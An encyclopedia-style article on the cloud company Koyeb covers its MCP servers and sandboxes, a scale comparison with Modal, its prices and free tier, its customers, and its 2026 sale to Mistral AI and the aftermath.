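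In the week of the sale, Koyeb also released "Koyeb Skills", a set of instructions for coding agents on managing a customer's applications on Koyeb. Sandboxes were still in public preview after the sale was announced.

### MCP servers

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard released by Anthropic for connecting AI models to outside tools and data. An MCP server is a program that offers such tools, for example a search of a company's documents, to any AI application that supports the standard.

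MCP servers suit a platform like Koyeb because an agent may call a tool several times in a minute and then not again for hours. Remote MCP servers originally had to hold a connection open to each user, and on Koyeb an open connection keeps an application running. A newer version of the standard lets a server handle each request separately. The server can then stop between requests, and when many arrive at once, any copy of the server can answer any request.

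In May 2025 Koyeb (2025) demonstrated this with a server whose only tool added two numbers. Koyeb ran zero to five copies of the server, depending on demand, and Anthropic's Claude Desktop application used the tool to add 42 and 42. The server had no password, so anyone who found its address could use it. Open access is harmless when a tool only adds numbers, but it would be unsafe for one that reads customer records, and Koyeb advised developers to add access controls to real servers.

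That July, Koyeb released a test version of its own MCP server, which let customers manage their Koyeb applications by giving an AI model instructions in ordinary language.

### How Koyeb's scale compared with Modal's

InfoQ (2026) described the sandbox market Koyeb entered as increasingly crowded and named E2B and Daytona. E2B gives each session its own Firecracker microVM. Daytona says it can create a sandbox in under 90 milliseconds. It uses Docker containers, which normally isolate code less strongly than microVMs.

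Modal has published the most detailed figures on scale. Weld and Adams's *Scaling to 1 million concurrent sandboxes in seconds* describes a system that Modal's engineers rebuilt over several months. InfoQ's *Beyond Kubernetes at Modal* (2026) covered the system in September.

| | Koyeb | Modal |
|---|---|---|
| Sandboxes or applications started per day | Thousands, by the teams it worked with | Millions, across all customers |
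| Running at once | No published figure | Up to 50,000 per customer, and one million in a demonstration |
| Time to start a new one | "Seconds" | Less than half a second for at least half of them, on the new system |

Thousands of sandboxes a day is a modest load. If customers started 5,000 a day and used each for ten minutes, about 35 would be running at any moment. Modal's *Code Sandbox for AI* reports that one customer, the application builder Lovable, ran more than a million sandboxes in 48 hours, with up to 25,000 at once. This is better evidence than the demonstration, in which Modal tested its own system without customers' work.

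The companies' hardware also differed in scale. Koyeb advertised that an application could grow to "hundreds of servers" within seconds. Weld and Adams write that a million sandboxes need many tens of thousands of machines, some of which may be virtual.

Modal reached a million sandboxes by removing central steps from scheduling. Its older system recorded every new sandbox in one database before a machine could start it, and the database became a bottleneck. In the new system, many scheduling servers work independently. Each keeps a slightly outdated list of which machines have room, picks one and contacts it directly. If that machine has since filled up, it rejects the request. Modal created the million sandboxes in less than a minute this way, although some took much longer than half a second to start because many were starting on the same machine.

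Koyeb's deployment process, as its engineers described it in 2023, was more like Modal's older system, because every order passed through one central database. Koyeb may have changed this for sandboxes, but a few thousand orders a day would not have strained the database.

Few customers need a million sandboxes. The main exceptions are those doing reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and its developers reward successful attempts. According to Weld and Adams, this can take hundreds of thousands of new sandboxes in a single burst. Koyeb named reinforcement learning as a use for its sandboxes when it launched them, but published nothing showing it could handle bursts of that size.

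## Prices, the free tier and the customers

Koyeb's customers paid by the second for their instances and, on most plans, a monthly subscription as well. The subscription bought room for more colleagues and more services (a service is an application or one part of it, such as a website or a background worker), along with better support. Koyeb's *Pro and Scale Plans*, from December 2024, gives the terms:

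| | Starter | Pro | Scale | Enterprise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly fee | None | $29 | $299 | From $1,000 |
| Computing included | $1 | $10 | $100 | $500 |
| Users | 1 | 10 | 50 | Unlimited |
| Services | 25 | 100 | 1,000 | Custom |
| Builds at the same time | 1 | 5 | 20 | Custom |
| Support | Basic | Standard | Direct Slack channel | Round the clock |
| Uptime guarantee | None | None | 99.9% | 99.99% |

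A 99.9% uptime guarantee allows about 45 minutes of downtime in a 31-day month. Pro and Scale replaced a single plan, Startup, which cost $79 a month. According to Koyeb's *Serverless Compute*, an older price page, Startup covered six users and already included the 99.9% guarantee and a Slack channel. After the change, a small team would pay $50 a month less if it could do without the guarantee and $220 more if it needed it. Starter, which has no fee, previously covered three users, so two people sharing a Starter account would now need Pro.

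### One month's bill

Suppose a team of four on the Pro plan runs a website on two small instances and background jobs on a micro instance, all day and all night. It also has a small database that never sleeps, and a language model on an L4 GPU that is awake for two hours on each of 22 working days. In a month of 31 days, the team owes the following before tax:

| Item | Calculation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
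| Website | 2 × 2,678,400 seconds × $0.000004 | $21.43 |
| Background jobs | 2,678,400 seconds × $0.000002 | $5.36 |
| Database | 2,678,400 seconds × $0.0000078 | $20.89 |
| Language model | 44 hours × $0.70 | $30.80 |
| Included computing | | −$10.00 |
| Pro subscription | | $29.00 |
| **Total** | | **$97.48** |

One person could run all of this on Starter for $77.48. A team running the same workload on Scale would pay $299, because the plan's $100 of included usage would cover it.

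Koyeb planned to charge $0.04 a gigabyte for outgoing data beyond the first 100 gigabytes a month, but was still not doing so in August 2026. It charged nothing for building an application. Billing began when the instance started, before the application was ready, so customers paid while a large AI model loaded.

Koyeb had no spending limit that customers could set, though it was working on one. The closest alternative was to set a low maximum number of instances. If a customer's payment failed, Koyeb could block new deployments after 7 days. It paused every instance after 14 days, and after 21 it began suspending the account and deleting its contents.

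The database in the example is PostgreSQL, a widely used open-source program, which Koyeb ran for its customers. Koyeb released the service as a public preview in November 2023 and later added larger versions with up to four gigabytes of memory. *Free Serverless Postgres*, a post by Alisdair Broshar, gives the $20.89 price for the one-gigabyte size. As with instances, Koyeb charged by the second and stopped idle databases, so a database for a rarely visited site would cost much less. Koyeb announced in May 2025 that the service had left preview, according to Systems Digest, which republishes summaries of company posts.

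### The free tier

Until February 2026, anyone could run one small website on Koyeb for free. Koyeb was competing for developers who had lost this option elsewhere. On 25 August 2022, Heroku announced the end of its free plans, saying that its staff were spending "an extraordinary amount of effort" on fraud and abuse. It would start shutting down free applications and deleting free databases on 28 November (Heroku, 2022).

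Koyeb had the same problem in October 2022, when cryptocurrency miners launched hundreds of deployments at once. Miners earn digital money by running huge numbers of calculations, so free processors are valuable to them. These miners ran their calculations on the machines Koyeb used to build applications, before there was any instance to charge for. Koyeb limited how many builds a customer could run at the same time, but abuse kept growing, and in December it began to require a payment card from everyone.

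Koyeb's *Sustaining free compute in a hostile environment*, a post from late 2023, describes these events and defends the free tier. Besides mining, Koyeb had found people using its servers to test stolen card numbers and distribute pirated material. Some abusers complained that it was hard to open several accounts. By then Koyeb had relaxed the card requirement because it put off honest newcomers, and asked for a card only if it could not automatically confirm that a new user was human.

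Koyeb said its "free tier will remain free" and gave commercial reasons for keeping it. Free users told the company what they needed, and those who liked the product might recommend it to an employer with money to spend. The founders had themselves relied on other companies' free tiers when they started, and were now paying for some of those products. Koyeb expected to afford the free tier by running on bare metal, which was cheaper than renting virtual machines, and by stopping idle applications.

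Koyeb's free tier became less generous. In 2022 and 2023 Koyeb gave each account $5.50 of credit a month, enough to run a micro instance with half a processor core. On 1 February 2024 it replaced the credit with a fixed free instance that had the same 512 megabytes of memory but only a tenth of a core. Koyeb later stopped free instances after an hour without traffic. It also cut the free database from 50 hours of activity a month to five, and by August 2026 it again required a payment card.

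Some users found the rules confusing. Shortly before the credit ended, a user named Artur wrote in the Koyeb forum thread *How to stop using koyeb?* that he wanted to leave without being charged. Someone replied that his account had no paid services and he would owe nothing. In another thread, *Free Tier pricing expectations*, a user could not remember choosing an instance size. Someone explained that Koyeb selected the Nano size by default. Nano costs $2.68 a month, so a newcomer who accepted the default could be billed for a website they thought was free.

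Threads active on Koyeb's forum in 2025 include "Is free not actually free?" and "Your organization is being deactivated". They drew four and six replies, which is too few to show how common such problems were.

On 17 February 2026, the day it announced its sale to Mistral, Koyeb closed the free tier to new users. It also said it would soon remove the Starter plan, so the lowest entry price rose from nothing to $29 a month. Existing accounts kept their plans. Koyeb explained that a free tier is "operationally intensive" and that it wanted to focus on AI infrastructure and on customers with Pro or higher plans.

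Koyeb had already complained in 2023 that fighting abuse took time away from building the product. Free computing had probably become cheaper to provide, since idle free applications now stopped after an hour. But Koyeb had less to gain from free users. In 2023 it needed them to spread the word to businesses that would pay. By February 2026 its whole team was about to work full-time on Mistral Compute, and Mistral already had its own business customers. Koyeb therefore kept its 2023 promise only to people who had signed up in time.

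In August 2026 Koyeb's pricing FAQ still listed the free instance and offered Pro customers a downgrade to Starter. The page may have been out of date, but if it was accurate, a new user could get around the closure by paying for part of a month of Pro and then switching.

### Who used Koyeb

Koyeb reported over 50,000 developers and teams in 2023, and its investor Serena gave the same number for "developers and businesses". By 2026, Koyeb's home page advertised 100,000 developers. These are almost certainly counts of registered users, and probably include some who tried the service once and left. They may also include abusers with several accounts each.

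Koyeb was running "tens of thousands of applications" at the time of the sale. That figure is a better measure of use, but it isn't a count of customers either, because one customer could have thousands of applications. Neon's app.build created about 3,000 in three months. Strapi, which makes software for managing website content, moved its hosting service to Koyeb within weeks, and according to a Koyeb summary on Systems Digest, thousands of Strapi projects were deploying every day. Koyeb does not appear to have said how many of its users paid.

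Koyeb's *Customer Stories* names some of its customers, including Kong, which makes software for managing connections between programs, and a housing research project at the University of British Columbia. Another customer, Bullsheet, a portfolio-analysis company owned by the trading platform eToro, moved services to Koyeb from Amazon's cloud, as Systems Digest also records. Three of the stories describe customers' work in more detail. Koyeb wrote them as marketing, so they are better evidence of what people ran on the platform than of how well it served customers in general.

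**Globula** makes a science-fiction game played by moving around the real world. It first ran the game on a single 32-processor server in its office, with one internet provider, and every update took the game offline for five or six minutes. According to Koyeb's *Globula* (2025), the company compared more than 20 hosting services before choosing Koyeb. On Koyeb, it ran the game's Python programs, the player database and a search engine holding 400 gigabytes of world maps, with copies of the game in Europe, Asia and North America. Updates no longer took the game offline.

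Koyeb added instances automatically when 10,000 people joined through Globula's app on Telegram in one hour. That is about three new users a second, a modest load for a web service, although each would have sent many requests. Koyeb does not say how many instances it added or what they cost. Globula hoped to reach 200,000 players a day.

**Anyshift** sells an AI assistant that answers questions about a company's servers and code. Koyeb (2025) describes a demonstration for a large business with 25,000 server instances on Amazon's cloud and 200 code repositories, which Anyshift had turned into a map with millions of points and connections. Only Anyshift's software ran on Koyeb. As the client's staff asked more questions, Anyshift saw the load rising and added Koyeb instances within seconds.

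Anyshift's technology chief, Stephane Jourdan, said that on Amazon's EC2 the team would have had to stop and restart machines, losing 20 minutes in the middle of the demonstration. That is true of moving to a bigger EC2 machine, but a team that had prepared its application to run on several machines could have added more without stopping the first. Koyeb saved Anyshift that preparation. Anyshift also belonged to Koyeb's startup program, which gave young companies up to $30,000 in credits, so it may have been paying little or nothing at the time.

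**eXalt**, a French consulting firm with over 1,200 consultants, wanted an assistant like ChatGPT for staff working at clients that did not allow outside AI services. Koyeb (2025) reports that eXalt built its own on Koyeb. Some of the consultants may not have used it. Running its own assistant kept eXalt's questions away from AI companies such as OpenAI, but they still passed through Koyeb's servers, so a client that objected to any outside company handling its data would also have objected to Koyeb.

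Koyeb also looked for customers in person. In September 2025 it organized AI Engineer Paris, a conference for developers building products with AI, and its *Events Terms of Service* (2025) names it as the ticket seller. The conference received more than 500 talk proposals, according to a Koyeb post listed by Plushcap, which tracks company blogs. An evening on coding agents with OpenAI and the software company LangChain followed in early 2026 and drew over 350 signups, according to Koyeb's summary on Systems Digest. These events attracted the developers Koyeb wanted for its GPUs and sandboxes, but it gave no figure for how many became customers.

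### Revenue

Koyeb does not appear to have published its revenue, and no annual accounts seem to be publicly available under its company number. French law lets small companies keep their income statements confidential.

The only revenue figure in circulation, $2.6 million in 2025, comes from *How Koyeb grew to $2.6M revenue with a 24 person team*, a profile on GetLatka, a site that collects data about software companies. The profile does not state whether the figure came from an interview or an estimate. It also describes Koyeb as a New York company that never raised outside money, but Koyeb was based near Paris and had raised about $8.6 million.

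The amount could be right. If 20,000 applications each ran on one small instance all year and every customer paid, Koyeb would have earned about $2.5 million. But some applications were free and many slept most of the time, while those on GPUs brought in far more. Outsiders don't know the mix, so they can't tell whether the company's revenue was closer to a few hundred thousand dollars or several million.

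## The sale to Mistral AI and what followed

On 17 February 2026, Koyeb announced that it had signed a binding agreement to join Mistral AI. Ownership would change only when the sale closed, which Koyeb said depended on conditions it did not list. The companies did not disclose the price. Koyeb's team was due to join Mistral's engineers in March.

Koyeb's founders and investors, including Serena and ISAI, agreed to sell their shares to Mistral, according to *Walter Billet advised Koyeb's founders and financial shareholders*, a Chambers notice about the sellers' law firm. Mistral was buying the company itself and not just its software, so Koyeb could keep its contracts with customers and suppliers after the sale.

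Landauro, Techzine and The Next Web's *Mistral AI buys cloud startup Koyeb* correctly described an agreement to buy Koyeb. SiliconANGLE prematurely reported that day that Mistral "has acquired" the company.

The sale has almost certainly closed since then, though neither company appears to have announced the date. The best evidence is French Tech Journal's *Breaking Down Mistral AI's Bargain Acquihire Of Koyeb*, which refers to later disclosures of what Mistral paid. On 1 April, Shih still described a definitive agreement, but may only have been repeating the February announcement. If the team moved in March as planned, the sale probably closed around then, because staff seldom transfer to a buyer before it owns the company.

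### Mistral Compute at the time of the sale

Mistral Compute rents out the kind of infrastructure Mistral uses to train and run its own models. Koyeb described the service's starting point as 40 megawatts of data center capacity and 18,000 Nvidia Blackwell GPUs, the generation of chips that includes the B200. That is about 2.2 kilowatts per GPU, including power for the rest of the servers and cooling. Koyeb did not say how many of the GPUs were already running.

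A week earlier, Mistral had announced a €1.2 billion investment in new data centers in Sweden. The dates below come from Mistral AI's *The frontier AI cloud*, except the last, which comes from Mistral AI's *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026). GB200 and GB300 are Nvidia systems that combine Blackwell GPUs with Nvidia CPUs.

| Date | Mistral Compute |
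|---|---|
| April 2025 | Mistral approves the idea and starts buying equipment |
| June 2025 | Mistral announces the service |
| July 2025 | The first GB200 racks arrive |
| December 2025 | GB300 systems arrive, and an early version of the software runs on the GB200s |
| February 2026 | The GB200s enter production, and the Swedish project with EcoDataCenter is under way |
| March 2026 | The first outside customers start using the service |
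| August 2026 | Mistral announces a plan for up to one gigawatt of capacity by 2030 |

Mistral agreed to buy Koyeb before Mistral Compute had any outside customers. Mistral had far more hardware, but Koyeb had years of experience billing customers by the second, isolating their programs from one another and dealing with those who abused the service.

### Why the companies wanted the deal

Mistral's chief technology officer, Timothée Lacroix, said that Koyeb would speed up work on Mistral Compute and "contribute to building a true AI Cloud". Techzine reported that Mistral, which then had sales of about $400 million a year, was aiming for $1 billion in revenue in 2026. A company that rents out computing as well as models can earn more from each customer and depends less on other cloud providers to run those models.

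Koyeb's founders wrote that they shared Lacroix's goal of building first-rate infrastructure for AI, and that joining Mistral was a chance to build it faster in Europe. Léger added that Koyeb would have "the support and resources of a global AI leader". The resources were probably a large part of the attraction, since Koyeb had raised about €8 million in total and Mistral was about to spend 150 times as much in Sweden alone. Koyeb could rent GPUs for its customers, but it could not have built data centers on that scale.

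The Next Web presented the purchase as part of a European effort to offer an alternative to the American clouds of Amazon, Microsoft and Google. That is a much larger task than running AI models well, because businesses also use those clouds for databases, file storage and many other services. Moving one application away from the rest can be slow and expensive, which is why Koyeb had opened its region on Amazon's cloud. Koyeb brought Mistral application hosting and a small database service, but Mistral was still far from having a general-purpose cloud, and Lacroix's phrase "AI Cloud" suggests a narrower aim.

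### The four uses Mistral named for Koyeb

According to Techzine, Mistral expected Koyeb to help with sandboxes and MCP servers, running models on customers' own hardware, using GPUs more efficiently, and scaling inference. Koyeb's existing products suited some of these tasks much better than others.

Koyeb and Mistral matched most closely on sandboxes and MCP servers, which Koyeb's platform already ran. SiliconANGLE reported that Mistral already had a sandboxing feature for users of its code-writing models and would use Koyeb's technology to improve it.

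No Koyeb product matches the second use. Koyeb ran applications on servers it controlled, and it does not appear to have sold software for customers to install in their own buildings. It had set up its platform on several suppliers' machines, and installing Mistral's models on a bank's servers would call for similar skills, but Koyeb would have less control over the hardware and the network. The use matters a great deal to Mistral, which wrote in August 2026 that most of its customers ran its models in their own data centers and cloud environments.

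Koyeb could offer scale-to-zero to make better use of GPUs. For a company with 18,000 GPUs, software that kept another 5% of them busy would be like having 900 more. At the $5.50 an hour that Koyeb charged for a B200, those would bring in about $3.7 million a month. But even a small model took up a whole GPU on Koyeb, and Light Sleep did not cover GPUs.

Koyeb's autoscaler could already scale inference by running more copies of a model as more people used it. Koyeb does not appear to have published how many GPUs it managed at once, so outsiders can't tell whether it had tested the system at close to Mistral's scale.

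### What Koyeb promised its customers

Koyeb answered customers' likely questions in its announcement:

- **Service:** Koyeb would keep operating "without disruption" and gradually become a core part of Mistral Compute.
- **Plans:** Nothing would change for organizations that already had a plan, even though the free tier was closing to new ones.
- **Billing:** Koyeb would continue to bill customers through its own system.
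- **Accounts:** Customers would not need a Mistral account.
- **Support:** The forum and the in-app chat would stay open.
- **Data:** Koyeb would not transfer customers' data to Mistral immediately.

Most of these promises had no end date, but they were not permanent. Koyeb also said it would tell customers if anything changed with billing, accounts or data. The promise about data was the weakest because it covered only the near future. It was also less reassuring for customers who did not want Mistral to have any power over their data, because once the sale closed, Mistral owned the company that held the data, even if it stayed on the same servers.

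Koyeb also wrote that its entire team would be "fully dedicated" to Mistral Compute. With about 16 people, it could hardly have kept a separate group to develop the old platform. The two promises are compatible if Koyeb's platform was going to become part of Mistral Compute, as Koyeb told users on its forum to expect "in the coming months".

### What happened to the platform

Koyeb continued to improve its service for at least a couple of weeks after the announcement. Its last regular product update appears to be *Changelog #112*, from around the beginning of March. *Changelog #112* announced faster deployments, a fix to scale-to-zero, and a video on running GitHub Copilot, a competitor of Mistral's coding agent, in a Koyeb sandbox. Koyeb had published these updates about every two weeks that winter, and they appear to have stopped in the month the team was due to move to Mistral.

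The service itself lasted longer, and in August 2026 Koyeb still had prices and documentation online under its own name. These included instructions for new customers, who had to give a payment card. Koyeb still described some features as previews and some charges as planned, so much of the product had apparently not changed since the winter.

As of December 2026, Koyeb does not appear to have announced an end to new sign-ups, a move to Mistral accounts or billing, or a transfer of data. Its name has therefore probably survived, and the promises to existing customers seem to have been kept. There is less evidence of the promised integration. Mistral does not mention Koyeb in its description of Mistral Compute, which dates from August 2026 or later, or in its August announcement of new services.

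Those services also differ from Koyeb's. Mistral does not describe anything like Koyeb's hosting of customers' own containers. It lets customers choose whether to run models in Europe or the United States, and sells a "Priority Tier" with an uptime guarantee. It has begun to host other developers' open models, starting with GLM-5.2 from the Chinese company Z.ai. Customers can also reserve whole machines and manage jobs with Slurm, a scheduling program common on supercomputers.

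Mistral could still be using Koyeb's software where customers can't see it, for example to decide which GPUs run which model. But Mistral was already running an early version of its own software in December 2025, two months before it agreed to buy Koyeb, so having a working cloud is no evidence that the cloud uses Koyeb's technology.

### Mistral's cloud coding agents

Among Mistral's products, the sandboxes for its coding agents are the most likely to use Koyeb's technology. Mistral introduced these agents, which work in its cloud, in April 2026. According to Mistral AI's *Get started with Vibe Code Web*, a developer connects a GitHub repository and describes a task, such as fixing a failing test. The agent copies the repository into a "managed cloud sandbox", inspects the code and runs commands there. It then sends its changes to GitHub as a separate branch or a pull request, which the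 developer can review before accepting the changes.

No public source seems to tie the new agents to Koyeb's technology, and Mistral's guide to the agents does not mention Koyeb. A connection is still plausible. Mistral had named sandboxes as one of its reasons for the purchase, and Koyeb's engineers were due to join Mistral a few weeks before the new agents came out. Koyeb's February tutorial also had Mistral's agent do much the same job in a Koyeb sandbox, though without saving the result. But Mistral already had a sandboxing feature before the sale, and a few weeks is not long to replace the system underneath a product.

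### From 40 megawatts to one gigawatt

On 11 August 2026, Mistral announced that it planned to build up to one gigawatt of capacity in Europe by 2030, 25 times the 40 megawatts it started with. To support this, it is asking large companies to commit to buying computing power for several years. In return, they receive "European Compute Units", which they can spend on any Mistral Compute product as their needs change. Mistral argues that the combined commitments can support larger data centers than any one customer could.

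The chip-equipment maker ASML, the shipping group CMA CGM, the travel technology company Amadeus and the French public investor Caisse des Dépôts endorsed the plan in Mistral's announcement. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*, adds the consulting firm Capgemini to the backers and notes that they are buying computing power that does not exist. The headline goes further than the announcement, in which Mistral says it plans to build up to one gigawatt but does not say how much the companies have agreed to buy. ASML is also a major shareholder in Mistral, so its support is weaker evidence of outside demand than an ordinary customer's.

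Companies that buy European Compute Units commit for years, which gives Mistral the predictable income it needs to build, whereas Koyeb's customers could leave at any time and paid nothing while their applications were stopped. Serverless software could still be useful under these contracts, because a company with a fixed allowance would want its idle applications to stop using it up. Mistral has not said whether it plans to offer this.

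### Later acquisitions and Koyeb's price

Koyeb was the first of at least five companies that Mistral bought in 2026. FrenchWeb's *Avec New Material, MISTRAL veut maîtriser le passage du modèle au produit* (2026) reports four acquisitions up to October, and Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral rachète SkipLabs et crée une équipe dédiée aux langages* reports another in November.

| Company | Month | What it does |
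|---|---|---|
| Koyeb | February | Runs applications and AI models in the cloud |
| Emmi AI | May | Uses AI to speed up engineering simulations |
| Pimento | September | Generates advertising material |
| New Material | October | Designs AI software around a client's work |
| SkipLabs | November | Builds programming tools, including ones that check code |

Mistral assigned several of these teams to its own products. Pimento's staff joined the team behind Vibe, Mistral's assistant, and SkipLabs's six engineers formed a group working on ways to check code written by AI agents. A person close to the Pimento deal said that Mistral was more interested in the developers' skills than in the customers (Paquette and Rees, 2026, *Mistral AI boucle le rachat d'une start-up spécialisée dans la pub*). French Tech Journal similarly calls the Koyeb purchase an "acquihire", the purchase of a company mainly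 to hire its staff. Mistral did reassign Koyeb's whole team, which fits that description, but it also kept the platform running for paying customers.

Paquette and Rees put Pimento's price at about €3.8 million. Dina (2026), in *Mistral buys Paris adtech startup Pimento in its third acquisition of 2026*, also cites a report by the news site Sifted, based on documents, of €12.7 million in cash and shares. Mistral confirmed neither figure. Kitson (2026), in *Mistral makes third acquisition of 2026*, reports that Mistral paid €3.6 million in cash for 48% of Pimento and 244,786 new Mistral shares for the rest, so the lower figure probably covers only the cash.

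The breakdown also implies that Mistral paid some sellers at a higher rate than others. The cash payment valued all of Pimento at €7.5 million, while the payment of about €9.1 million in shares for 52% of the company valued it at €17.5 million. Kitson does not say which sellers received cash or shares. A buyer that wants a startup's founders to stay may prefer to pay them in shares, which give them a stake in the buyer's future.

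French Tech Journal reports that disclosures since February reveal what Mistral paid for Koyeb, how the deal was structured and how it valued the company. These details appear to be available only behind the publication's paywall. Reports on Mistral's later purchases do not repeat the price, although Kitson includes an estimate of €330 million for Emmi AI.

French Tech Journal's headline calls the price a "bargain". That could mean the price was low compared with Koyeb's valuation in its seed round, an estimated $29 million or more, which would have disappointed the seed investors. It could also mean only that the price was small for a buyer worth €11.7 billion, in which case those investors could still have made a good profit.
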